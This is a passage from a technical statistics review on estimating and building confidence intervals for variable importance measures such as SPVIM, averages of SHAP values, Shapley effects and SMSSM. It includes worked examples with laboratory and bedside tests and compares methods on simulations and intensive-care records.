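$$\mathrm{Var}(g) - \mathrm{Var}(\mu) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mu, g - \mu) + \mathrm{Var}(g - \mu) .$$

The covariance term is a first-order error. It would vanish if the model's errors were uncorrelated with the true regression function, but shrinkage makes predictions too low where the true values are high.

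Owen and Prieur could safely use explained variance because they studied known functions. An analyst who puts a fitted model into the same formula loses the protection against errors in that model.

It is possible to repair the second formula. If the outcome and the predictions both have mean zero,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) - E\{Y - g(X)\}^2 = E[g(X)^2] + 2E\bigl[g(X)\{Y - g(X)\}\bigr] .$$

Dividing the left side by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the first formula. The right side is the explained variance plus a correction, which is zero for the oracle. For the shrunken model, the explained variance is 0.81 and the correction is 0.18. Their sum, 0.99, again gives an R-squared of 0.495. The first formula therefore already includes the correction. In other problems, statisticians have to derive a correction and add it, often using methods called targeted learning. *Nonparametric variable importance assessment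 using machine learning techniques* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) used those methods to build an earlier estimator of variable importance.

Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the robustness of SPVIM to its definition as an optimum. That is right for an estimator that scores the fitted models with $V$, but the example shows that another estimator of the same optimum can be sensitive to errors in those models. Whitehouse and colleagues contrast SPVIM with averages of SHAP values, for which a plug-in estimator would need model errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Even a simple, correctly specified parametric model does not achieve this, so such averages need an explicit correction.

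### Accuracy and the patients near one half

The argument from a smooth maximum does not apply directly to classification accuracy, because a classifier's prediction jumps from 0 to 1 as the estimated probability crosses one half. Whether the loss in accuracy is still second-order depends on how many patients have probabilities close to one half.

A fitted model makes the wrong call for a patient only if its estimate and the true probability $\mu(x)$ lie on opposite sides of one half. The true probability must then be closer to one half than the size of the model's error. A wrong call for such a patient costs little, since it lowers the chance of being right by only $|2\mu(x) - 1|$. If $e$ is the largest error the model makes for any patient, the total loss of accuracy is at most

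$$2e \cdot P\bigl(0 < |\mu(X) - \tfrac12| \le e\bigr) .$$

Suppose the true probabilities of survival are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model's estimates are all 0.05 too high. The model then wrongly predicts survival for the 5% of patients whose true probability lies between 0.45 and 0.5. For these patients, predicting survival instead of death lowers the chance of being correct by 0.05 on average, so overall accuracy falls by 0.0025. If the estimates were 0.10 too high, accuracy would fall by 0.01. Doubling the error quadruples the loss of accuracy, as it does for R-squared.

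The *margin condition* generalizes this. It requires the proportion of patients within $t$ of one half, excluding those exactly at one half, to be at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. The loss is then at most proportional to $e^{1+\alpha}$.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Loss of accuracy at most proportional to | Largest error must shrink faster than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | $e$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
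| 1/2 | $e^{3/2}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
| 1 | $e^2$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| 3 | $e^4$ | $n^{-1/8}$ |

Evenly spread probabilities have $\alpha = 1$. If the patients' probabilities cluster more tightly around one half, $\alpha$ is smaller and the error can be close to first order. If few are near one half, errors in the fitted model can affect accuracy less than they affect R-squared. Audibert and Tsybakov used the margin condition to disprove a conjecture that classifiers obtained by rounding estimated probabilities generally converge more slowly than those trained directly to make few mistakes. For sufficiently smooth functions with a large $\alpha$, they constructed classifiers whose loss shrinks faster than $1/n$.

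The table uses the largest error because a small average error can hide large errors for patients whose probability is near one half, who matter most. If a model is wrong by $\delta$ only for patients whose probability is within $\delta$ of one half, and $\alpha = 1$, its mean squared error is on the order of $\delta^3$, but the loss of accuracy can be on the order of $\delta^2$. An analyst who knows only the root mean squared error would therefore need it to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$.

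For SPVIM, this problem can arise with the empty set, where every patient has the same estimated probability. If 49% of patients survive, the best constant guess is death, which is right 51% of the time. But in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 patients, more than half survive, and the analyst would guess survival instead. That guess is right only 49% of the time in the population, so the average loss in accuracy is about 0.005. The estimated survival rate has a typical error of 0.016, and the loss is about 20 times the square of that error, 0.00025. When exactly half of patients survive, both guesses are equally accurate, but the fitted guess does not converge to either one as the sample grows, so the remainder $r_n$ need not become negligible.

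The other two scores fall between these cases. AUC falls when a model ranks two patients in the wrong order, so it is sensitive to errors when many pairs of patients have nearly equal probabilities. Deviance is smooth, but it magnifies errors near 0 and 1. Predicting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.02 lowers the score by about 0.004 before rescaling, compared with 0.0002 for predicting 0.49 when the true probability is 0.50.

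### A good model is needed for every set

Williamson and Feng's theorem requires the fitted models to converge fast enough for every set of variables. A method that does so for the full set may not do so for smaller ones, because the oracle for a smaller set also depends on how the missing variables relate to those that remain.

Suppose $X_2$ is body temperature, normally distributed and standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. Let $X_1$ be a marker of inflammation that is high when temperature is high or low, so $X_1$ is $X_2^2$ plus noise with variance 1. The outcome is $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. A linear regression on both variables has the right form, but the oracle for temperature alone is $X_2^2$, and the best-fitting straight line to that curve is flat.

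| | True value | Limit of the estimate with linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, inflammation alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| R-squared, temperature alone | 0.50 | 0 |
| R-squared, both | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **SPVIM, inflammation** | **0.50** | **0.75** |
| **SPVIM, temperature** | **0.25** | **0** |

More patients would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values, and the analyst couldn't detect the error from the full model's fit, which would be excellent. Similarly, if the analyst uses additive trees when the outcome is the product of two random signs, the estimated SPVIMs approach zero instead of 0.5 each. These estimates measure each variable's importance to the best additive prediction, not the SPVIM for unrestricted functions.

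The example with temperature also shows that an estimated SPVIM can be too high. No fitted model can score higher in the population than the oracle for its set, so, apart from sampling error, each set's predictiveness tends to be too low. But a gain is the difference between two such scores:

$$\text{estimated gain} \approx \text{true gain} - \text{loss}(s \cup \{j\}) + \text{loss}(s) ,$$

where each loss is the predictiveness that the fitted model lacks compared with the oracle. If the model without the variable is the worse of the two, the gain comes out too high. If adding a useless variable makes the model harder to fit, the gain comes out negative, which is one source of the small negative estimates that Williamson and Feng report. The total over all variables depends only on the full set and the empty set. Under R-squared, where the average is easy to estimate, this total therefore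 tends to be too low.

Errors in fitting can only lower a model's predictive performance, so an analyst comparing several algorithms for the same set of variables should generally prefer the one that scores highest on patients left out of training. The best algorithm may differ between sets.

### When the score itself needs a model

So far, computing a score has required only predictions and observed outcomes. In some studies, however, the outcome to be predicted is not observed for everyone. For example, a hospital may want to know which variables predict how patients would fare if all of them took a drug, although only some did. In a study of five-year survival, some patients leave before the five years are over.

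One remedy is to give more weight to the observed patients who resemble the unobserved ones. If severely ill patients have a 20% chance of remaining in the study, each one who remains should count as five. If a fitted model puts that chance at 25%, each counts as only four, so the severely ill get 20% too little weight. The effect on the score is roughly proportional to this error, not to its square, because the true probability of remaining in the study does not maximize the score.

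Such scores need an explicit correction. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) develops a correction that uses two extra nuisance models, one for how long patients survive and one for how long they stay in the study. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) also contrasts this corrected estimator with the plug-in estimator for fully observed outcomes.

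The corrected estimator is *doubly robust*, which is different from the robustness of SPVIM. In a doubly robust estimator, the errors of two different models are multiplied together, so the estimate converges to the right value if either model does. In the plug-in estimator for SPVIM, each model's error is squared. This makes a small error very small, but no second model can compensate if the first never approaches the oracle.

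The survival method's double robustness covers the models for survival and for staying in the study, but not the estimated oracle, whose errors must separately have no first-order effect. The 2023 paper finds that they have none under mild conditions for AUC and for two scores that use squared error. It does not establish whether the same is true for the C-index, a popular measure of how well predictions rank patients by survival time, because no simple formula is available for the function that maximizes the C-index.

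## Confidence intervals for averages of SHAP values

Averages of SHAP values need an explicit correction even when the analyst observes every outcome because, unlike the scores behind SPVIM, they are not the maximum of anything. If $\hat\phi$ is an estimate of the SHAP curve $\phi$, the error in mean squared SHAP is

$$E[\hat\phi(X)^2] - E[\phi(X)^2] = 2E\bigl[\phi(X)\{\hat\phi(X) - \phi(X)\}\bigr] + E\{\hat\phi(X) - \phi(X)\}^2 .$$

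The first term on the right is a first-order error, like the covariance term in the formula for explained variance.

Whitehouse and colleagues derive corrections for marginal SHAP. They target the population average of $|\phi_j(X)|^p$, where $\phi_j$ is the marginal SHAP curve of the true regression function $\mu$. Setting $p = 1$ gives mean absolute SHAP and $p = 2$ gives mean squared SHAP.

### Two corrections for two nuisance models

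Marginal SHAP fills in a patient's missing inputs with other people's values. Let $\psi_j(X, X'; \mu)$ be the Shapley value when all the missing values come from one other person, $X'$. The SHAP value $\phi_j(X)$ is the average of $\psi_j(X, X'; \mu)$ over $X'$. The SHAP curve is therefore a nuisance model that depends on another nuisance model, the regression function $\mu$, so errors in the fitted regression carry over into the curve.

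For two independent patients, $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$, the corrected formula for mean squared SHAP averages

$$\phi_j(X)^2 + 2\phi_j(X)\bigl\{\psi_j(X, X'; \mu) - \phi_j(X)\bigr\} + \alpha(X')\bigl\{Y' - \mu(X')\bigr\} .$$

The middle term is the first correction. It compares the fitted SHAP curve with the SHAP values that the regression model implies, and cancels the first-order effect of errors in the curve. The second correction compares the regression model with observed outcomes and cancels the first-order effect of errors in that model. The weight $\alpha(x)$ measures how much mean squared SHAP would change if $\mu$ were slightly higher at $x$. Both corrections have mean zero when all the functions are correct.

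Suppose the laboratory test is the only input. The SHAP curve is then $x$, mean squared SHAP is 1, and $\alpha(x) = 2x$. An analyst estimates the curve as $0.9x$ and so uses $1.8x$ for $\alpha$. The table shows the result with two regression models.

| | Regression model $0.9x$ | Regression model $0.8x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $\hat\phi(X)^2$ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| First correction | 0 | −0.18 |
| Second correction | 0.18 | 0.36 |
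| **Corrected value** | **0.99** | **0.99** |

On the left, the curve already matches the regression model, so the first correction is zero. On the right, the first correction alone would make the estimate worse by pulling it toward a poorer model, but the second correction fixes this. In both cases, the error falls from 19% to 1%.

### Pairs of patients and the accuracy required

Since the formula involves two patients, the estimator averages it over all pairs, with each member of a pair taking each role in turn. This average is a U-statistic. In large samples, it behaves like an average over single patients, so it has an approximately normal distribution and a standard error proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. The theory assumes that the analyst fits the nuisance models on separate data.

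For mean squared SHAP, the error of the fitted SHAP curve must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the same rate that SPVIM requires of its models under R-squared. For $\alpha$ and the regression model, only the product of their errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so an accurate regression model can make up for a poor estimate of $\alpha$. The regression model must also be reasonably accurate for "shuffled" patients, created by combining some of one person's inputs with the rest of another's.

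Estimating $\alpha$ may be the hardest part. It is a weighted sum over all sets of variables that exclude the variable of interest, and with ten variables there are 512 such sets. Each set requires conditional averages of the SHAP curve and ratios of probability densities. SPVIM also needs a model for each set, but these are ordinary prediction models.

### Combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur

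The density ratio for a set $s$ is

$$\omega_s(x) = \frac{p_s(x_s)\,p_{-s}(x_{-s})}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of all the inputs, and $p_s$ and $p_{-s}$ are the densities of those inside and outside the set. It measures how much more common a combination is among shuffled patients than among real ones. Whitehouse and colleagues require $E[\omega_s(X)^{2+\epsilon}]$ to be finite for some $\epsilon > 0$.

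They call this a mild assumption, but for two jointly normal inputs it holds only if the correlation $\rho$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range,

$$E[\omega_s(X)^2] = \frac{1 - \rho^2}{\sqrt{1 - 4\rho^2}},$$

which is 1.1 at a correlation of 0.3, 3.8 at 0.49 and infinite from 0.5 onward.

The laboratory and bedside tests have a correlation of 0.8, so they violate the condition. A laboratory result of 2 with a bedside result of −2 is about five million times as common among shuffled patients as among real ones. For the laboratory test, the weight in the second correction is $\alpha(x) = x_1 + \omega(x)(x_1 - 0.8x_2)$. This weight has infinite variance, so the normal approximation fails in this example.

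The theory also requires every shuffled combination of values to be possible. In Williamson and Feng's intensive-care records, shuffling can give a patient a minimum heart rate above the maximum, which is impossible. SPVIM avoids this problem because it doesn't need predictions for shuffled patients.

### The kink in the absolute value

Mean absolute SHAP is the more popular summary, but it is harder to estimate. The first correction uses the slope of the function being averaged. The absolute value has a slope of 1 above zero, −1 below zero, and no slope at zero. If a patient's true SHAP value is zero, the fitted value may be slightly positive in one sample and slightly negative in the next, so the estimated slope keeps jumping between 1 and −1, however large the sample. We cannot rule out such patients, because a variable may be irrelevant for part of the population.

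Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with $|u| \tanh(\beta |u|)$. The hyperbolic tangent rises smoothly from 0 toward 1 as $|u|$ grows, so this function is close to $\beta u^2$ near zero and close to $|u|$ for larger values. With $\beta = 10$, a SHAP value of 0.01 becomes 0.001, 0.1 becomes 0.076, and 0.5 stays almost exactly 0.5.

Smoothing makes the average slightly too low. A larger $\beta$ reduces this bias but makes the bend at zero sharper, which increases the second-order error in proportion to $\beta$. So $\beta$ must grow with the sample size, but not too quickly.

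The right speed depends on how many patients have SHAP values that are close to zero without being zero. The theory assumes that the density of $|\phi_j(X)|$ at a small distance $t$ from zero is at most a constant times $t^{\delta - 1}$. The smoothing bias is then at most proportional to $\beta^{-(1+\delta)}$, which leads to these requirements:

| $\delta$ | $\beta$ must grow faster than | Error of the SHAP curve must shrink faster than |
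|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $n^{3/8}$ | $n^{-7/16}$ |
| 1 | $n^{1/4}$ | $n^{-3/8}$ |
| 3 | $n^{1/8}$ | $n^{-5/16}$ |

The last column assumes that $\beta$ grows only slightly faster than the minimum rate. For the laboratory test, $\delta$ is 1. With 10,000 patients and $\beta = 10$, smoothing lowers its mean absolute SHAP of 0.80 by about 0.003. But the SHAP curve must be more accurate than for mean squared SHAP, and the analyst doesn't know $\delta$. The theorem limits how fast $\beta$ may grow but doesn't give a value for a particular sample, so it makes sense to report results for several values of $\beta$.

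### Variables with no SHAP values, and a simulation

If a variable's SHAP value is zero for everyone, the normal approximation fails for the same reason as with SPVIM. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum $c$ for the estimated variance. (Their formula takes the smaller of $c$ and the estimated variance, but the larger fits their explanation.) With $c = 1$ and 1,000 patients, a 95% interval extends at least 0.062 on either side of the estimate. The minimum avoids splitting the sample, but it makes intervals too wide for variables whose true variance is below $c$. A sensible value of $c$ also depends on the outcome's units.

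In their experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the SHAP curve itself with two neural networks. The first predicts the outcome, and the second learns the SHAP values of one of five correlated normal inputs. They compare training the second network with and without a correction for errors in the first. They do not test by simulation whether their intervals cover the true values.

With the correction and both networks trained on all the data, the curve's mean squared error fell from 0.68 with 500 observations to 0.14 with 20,000. Without the correction and with the data divided between the networks, it fell from 1.75 to 0.29. This comparison combines the benefits of the correction and of using more data. The experiment was also favorable because the density ratios came from a normal model, which was correct here.

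The interval for mean squared SHAP requires the curve's mean squared error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which means by a factor of more than 6.3 over this range. With the correction, the error shrank by a factor of 4.8, although six runs are too few to measure the rate precisely. We therefore can't assume that neural networks of this kind are accurate enough for the intervals.

### An interval for conditional importance in a model

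Gnasso provides confidence intervals for the Shapley effects of a prediction function $f$. These effects are calculated from the squared distance between the full prediction, $f(X)$, and the expected prediction given a subset of the inputs. The main nuisance model here is the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones.

To estimate this distribution, Gnasso uses a *Gaussian copula*, which converts each input to a normal scale according to its rank, estimates the correlations on that scale, draws the missing inputs given the known ones, and converts the draws back to the original scale. For each patient, the estimator then adds the variables in 30 random orders. It uses 20 draws of the missing inputs to estimate the expected prediction before and after each variable is added.

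Squaring the distance between the full prediction and an average of 20 draws would also square the random error in that average, making every importance 5% too high on average. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two batches of ten, computes the distance from the full prediction to each batch's average, and multiplies the two distances. The batches have independent errors, so the product is correct on average.

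The expected prediction given a set of inputs is the function of those inputs closest to $f$, so errors in estimating it have only a second-order effect. But the calculation cannot correct errors in $f$ itself, because it never uses the outcomes. If the analyst of the laboratory and bedside tests uses $0.9x_1$ instead of the true regression function, the intervals are for 0.55 and 0.26 instead of 0.68 and 0.32. These intervals describe importance in that model and could miss the population values however large the sample.

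### Coverage with independent and correlated inputs

Gnasso tested the method with a known linear function of five independent normal inputs. In 100 replications with 500 observations each, the 95% intervals covered the true importance 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the input. This is consistent with correct coverage, because a coverage rate of 95% estimated from 100 replications has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

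When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%. In another 50 replications, coverage for the first input dropped as the sample grew, from 76% with 500 observations to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The bias disappeared with more data, but the spread of the estimates hardly shrank. Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when inputs are nearly collinear.

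The small number of random orders offers a simpler explanation. In this example, the first input adds 8.41 if it comes before the second and 0.76 if it comes after, and the average of these is its true importance of 4.585. If all the patients in a cross-fitting fold share the same 30 orders, the three folds use only 90 orders in total. The share in which the first input precedes the second then varies by chance, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.40 however many patients there are. Combining this with the method's reported standard errors closely reproduces the observed spread:

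| Observations | Reported standard error | Spread predicted with shared orders | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The formula for the estimator also uses the same orders for every patient. If this explanation is right, drawing new orders for each patient would fix the problem, but the more flexible copula that Gnasso suggests would not. The problem could not have appeared in the first simulation, because the order makes no difference when inputs are independent and their effects are additive. It could affect the intervals that Gnasso reports for California house prices, because latitude and longitude are strongly correlated there.

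### When the dependence model is wrong

A Gaussian copula can also misrepresent how the inputs depend on each other. Gnasso simulated two inputs that were most strongly related at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot reproduce. Coverage for these inputs fell to 80% and 88%.

Gnasso proves that the resulting bias is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dependence and the closest one that the copula can represent. The bound is zero when the copula family contains the true dependence, but it is usually too loose to be useful. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, no importance can exceed 1. With constants that work for every function with this range, the bound falls below 1 only when KL is less than about 0.002, which is roughly the divergence from ignoring a correlation of 0.06 between two normal inputs.

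### Intervals for a single patient

In *Shapley Curves*, Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022) construct confidence intervals for the conditional SHAP curve of the true regression function at one chosen point. They study two estimators. One fits a separate regression for each set of variables. The other fits a single regression on all the variables and averages it over the estimated conditional distribution of the variables left out of the set.

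Both estimators converge at the best possible rate for smooth functions and have the same variance in large samples. The second estimator has a larger bias, because the smoothing needed for a regression on all the variables is too much for smaller sets of them. Miftachov and colleagues expect the same problem with tree ensembles and neural networks.

Estimating the curve at one point takes far more data than estimating a population average. With five variables and a regression function that has two derivatives, halving the error takes about 23 times as many patients, compared with four times for an average. Since the normal approximation often works poorly in samples of realistic size, Miftachov and colleagues use a *wild bootstrap*, which creates artificial datasets by randomly rescaling the residuals and repeats the estimation on each one. Their version also reproduces the errors in the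 regressions on smaller sets of variables.

For the laboratory and bedside tests, the intervals discussed so far have these targets:

| Interval | Target | Laboratory test | Bedside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson and Feng | SPVIM for R-squared | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Mean absolute marginal SHAP | 0.80 | 0 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Mean squared marginal SHAP | 1.00 | 0 |
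| Gnasso | Shapley effect of the model $x_1$ | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Miftachov and colleagues | Conditional SHAP for a patient with results of 0.5 and 2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

### Intervals for a whole curve

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* develops confidence bands for a whole curve that shows how much each variable contributes to differences in how much patients benefit from a treatment. This is a conditional SHAP curve, except that the payoff is the expected treatment effect instead of the expected outcome. The method also works for ordinary predictions.

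The bands are for a smoothed version of the curve. At each point, the smoothed curve is a weighted sum of SHAP values across the population, with more weight on patients near that point. These sums can be estimated much more accurately than a single point on the original curve, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose an input $x$ has a standard normal distribution and its SHAP value is $x$, and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a peak of 1. The smoothed curve is then 0.28 at $x = 1$ but 0.11 at $x = 3$, because few patients have values near 3.

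The smoothed curve is more useful for testing whether a variable matters. With suitable weights, it is zero everywhere only if the original curve is zero for practically every patient. Unlike SPVIM or mean absolute SHAP, the curve can be negative, so its estimate keeps its ordinary sampling error when the variable is useless, and the test needs no artificial noise. In simulations with 250 to 2,000 observations, the test controlled false positives well but had little power in the smaller samples.

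*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* applies the method to 597 previously infected participants in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The outcome was the level of antibodies against an Omicron strain about six weeks after the first dose. The Shapley analysis found evidence that two of the six variables were important, the participant's country and the level of these antibodies before vaccination. The vaccine raised antibodies more in people who started with low levels.

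## What experiments comparing the two have found

Williamson and Feng compared SPVIM with mean absolute SHAP on simulated data with known SPVIMs and on hospital records. SPVIM did better in both comparisons, partly because they judged SHAP against a target it was not designed for.

### A simulation with 200 variables

The simulation has 200 normal variables with variance 1, and three of them affect the outcome. $X_1$ contributes its sign, $X_3$ contributes a step function that rises from −6 to 4 in steps of 2, and $X_5$ contributes a function that switches between −1 and 1. The noise has variance 1. Four other variables predict the outcome only through correlation: $X_{11}$ has a correlation of 0.7 with $X_1$, $X_{12}$ and $X_{13}$ each have a correlation of 0.3 with $X_3$, and $X_{14}$ has a correlation of 0.05 with $X_5$. The remaining 193 variables do not help predict the outcome.

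Williamson and Feng generated 1,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 500 to 4,000. They fitted boosted trees with one split per tree, drew $2n$ sets of variables and scored each set by R-squared with five-fold cross-fitting.

In larger samples, the errors, interval coverage and false positive rate of the SPVIM estimates matched the theory. The test for zero importance detected $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ nearly every time, but it had little power to detect the four correlated variables, especially in small samples.

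Williamson and Feng compared rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. SPVIM estimates agreed with the true ranking more closely than mean absolute SHAP did.

Errors in the fitted models are not the only reason for this gap. We can remove them by calculating mean absolute SHAP for the true regression function:

| Variable | True SPVIM | Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | Mean absolute SHAP, conditional |
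|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | 0.291 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| $X_5$ | 0.228 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_1$ | 0.192 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| $X_{11}$ | 0.037 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $X_{12}$ and $X_{13}$, each | 0.010 | 0 | 0.12 |
| $X_{14}$ | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Each useless variable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP cannot reproduce the true ranking, however large the sample. It ties $X_1$ with $X_5$ because both contribute plus or minus 1 with equal chance, whereas SPVIM ranks $X_1$ lower because it assigns some of $X_1$'s credit to $X_{11}$. Marginal SHAP also assigns zero importance to the four correlated variables. Conditional SHAP would rank all the variables correctly, but for a sum of single-variable functions, such as these one-split trees, the usual SHAP software computes the marginal version.

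The simulation therefore shows that marginal SHAP is a poor substitute for SPVIM when variables are correlated, but not that SHAP describes the fitted trees badly. It also could not have revealed the flaw in the R package's sampling rule, because the average of a variable's first and last gains almost exactly equals its SPVIM in this simulation.

### Intensive-care patients

Williamson and Feng then analyzed the 4,000 intensive-care records described earlier, which come from the research database MIMIC-II. They used the 37 variables to predict death in hospital and measured predictiveness by AUC. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with ensembles of five neural networks, then checked how well the two importance rankings agreed.

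They did the same for mean absolute SHAP and for LIME, which explains each patient's prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behavior near that patient. For LIME, they ranked variables by how often these simple models selected them.

| Method | Kendall's tau between trees and networks | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| SPVIM | 0.71 | 2 hours for each type of model |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.37 | A few minutes with Tree SHAP, about 20 hours with Kernel SHAP |
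| LIME | 0.39 | 4 hours for trees, 1.7 hours for networks |

Without ties, a tau of 0.71 would mean that the two rankings order about 86% of variable pairs the same way, compared with about 69% for a tau of 0.37. In its two hours, SPVIM covered only 119 distinct subsets, far fewer than the paper's sampling rule implies.

The higher agreement is good but limited evidence for SPVIM. Both analyses estimate the same population quantity, so a low tau would have meant that at least one of them was badly wrong. But a high tau does not prove that the rankings are accurate, since ranking the variables alphabetically in both analyses would give a tau of 1. The two analyses also used the same 4,000 patients, so an unrepresentative sample could have distorted both rankings in the same way.

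The confidence intervals, which Williamson and Feng describe as quite wide, give a better idea of this uncertainty. All the variables together can raise AUC by at most 0.5, so the 37 SPVIMs average at most 0.014, and even a small standard error can make the order of most variables uncertain. In the plot of the results, the 17 lowest-ranked variables for the neural networks appear in alphabetical order, which suggests that their estimates are tied, probably at zero.

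If the trees and the networks use different variables, accurate explanations of them should differ, so the low agreement between the SHAP rankings is not necessarily a fault. Some of the disagreement may also come from the software. Tree SHAP cannot explain neural networks, so the networks' values must have come from another method, which may treat missing inputs differently or explain predictions on another scale.

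Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor proxies for population importance. This conclusion follows from the disagreement between the rankings, whatever its cause, because two different rankings cannot both match the population ranking.

They also object that SHAP gave very different values to the lowest, average and highest readings of the same measurement, although these are highly correlated. The networks' rankings for blood urea and for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, show the pattern:

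| Variable | Rank by SPVIM | Rank by mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Urea, lowest | 4 | 1 |
| Urea, average | 2 | 15 |
| Urea, highest | 5 | 17 |
| Coma scale, lowest | 14 | 10 |
| Coma scale, average | 3 | 2 |
| Coma scale, highest | 1 | 9 |

SPVIM ranks the three urea readings close together, as we would expect if they carry nearly the same information, but it doesn't do this for the coma scale readings. SHAP's different ranks for the urea readings may be accurate if the network relies on the lowest reading and largely ignores the other two.

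### Finding the variables in the true formula

Another test of a measure is whether it identifies the variables that generate the outcome. In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) argue that even a very accurate model can be misleading about which variables these are. In their example, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and $X_3$ is a noisy copy of $X_1 + X_2$. A boosted tree splits first on $X_3$ because it is the best single predictor, although $X_3$ adds no information once the model has $X_1$ and $X_2$.

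A measure is called *selective* if it gives positive weight only to variables in the true formula. SPVIM is not selective. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1, the SPVIMs of the three variables are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20.

The method that de Marchi and colleagues propose, SMSSM, has four steps:

1. Draw random sets of at least two variables and fit a model to each.
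2. Refit each model without each of its variables in turn, and record how much the loss rises.
3. Keep only the sets that predict best, which in the experiments were the top 25%.
4. Average each variable's recorded losses over those sets.

Unlike SPVIM, SMSSM averages only over sets of variables that already predict well. The laboratory and bedside tests form only one set of at least two variables, so SMSSM gives them the same values as LOCO.

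De Marchi and colleagues compared SMSSM with LOCO, SHAP, XGBoost's built-in importance score and model class reliance (MCR), which averages importance over many models of similar accuracy. They used six simulated datasets. For three of them, the score is the angle between the estimated and true importance weights, where 0 is perfect and 1.57 is the worst possible. For the other three, it is the share of the weight on variables in the true formula. (The paper at one point describes this as the share on the *other* variables, but also says that higher is better.)

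| Dataset | XGBoost | SHAP | MCR | LOCO | SMSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angle, lower is better** | | | | | |
| Simple strong collinearity | 1.49 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Multivariate strong collinearity | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Strong collinearity, more variables | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| **Share, higher is better** | | | | | |
| Weak collinearity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
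| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy polynomial | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

SMSSM was best or second best on every dataset. Its largest advantages over LOCO came with strong collinearity.

The study does not include or cite SPVIM, so it gives no direct evidence of how the two compare. SPVIM would probably score badly on the mediation dataset, in which some variables affect the outcome only through others. In the earlier chain of three variables, where only the last appears in the formula for the outcome, SPVIM gives 39% of the total to the other two. That would count as an error in this study, although those variables predict the outcome on their own. The angle scores are hard to interpret because there is more than one reasonable way to assign "true" weights to collinear variables.

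On real data, de Marchi and colleagues split each of four datasets in half and compared the importance weights from the two halves. The average angle between the two sets of weights was 0.52 for SMSSM and 0.72 for LOCO, and SMSSM was more consistent on three of the four datasets. They acknowledge that a method can be consistently wrong.

Under squared error, conditional averaging turns the best full model into the best model without $X_3$, so an unnecessary variable can be guaranteed zero importance without refitting. They also argue that only refitting can guarantee this, which is too strong. In practice, fitted models only approximate the best model, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in LOCO and SAGE estimates depends on the models' excess risk, meaning how far their loss exceeds the lowest possible.

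### Giving every method the same target

A fairer comparison requires all the methods to estimate the same population quantity. *SHAFF* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley effects divided by the variance of the outcome as that quantity, and these are the SPVIMs for R-squared. Its first experiment has 3,000 observations, a linear outcome, 11 correlated variables, two exact copies of one of them and two useless variables. The second has 10,000 observations, 15 variables and strong interactions.

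The SHAFF method fits one random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To predict without some variables, it ignores the splits on them and recalculates each tree's predictions from the training data. It also chooses sets of variables that often occur together along the trees' branches.

One of their comparisons keeps the rule for choosing sets fixed and changes only how the method predicts without the missing variables. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors over all variables.

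| How the method predicts without some variables | Linear outcome | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a new forest to each set | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ignores splits, as in SHAFF | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Averages over the marginal distribution | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Uses Tree SHAP's path-dependent rule | 1.18 | 1.49 |

The true importance values add up to 0.95, so the total error of the path-dependent rule is larger than the total importance. Refitting, which Williamson and Feng also use, was the most accurate but took much more computation than SHAFF. Marginal averaging did well with the linear outcome, but linearity alone does not ensure this. In the example of the two tests, which is also linear, its errors add up to 0.32.

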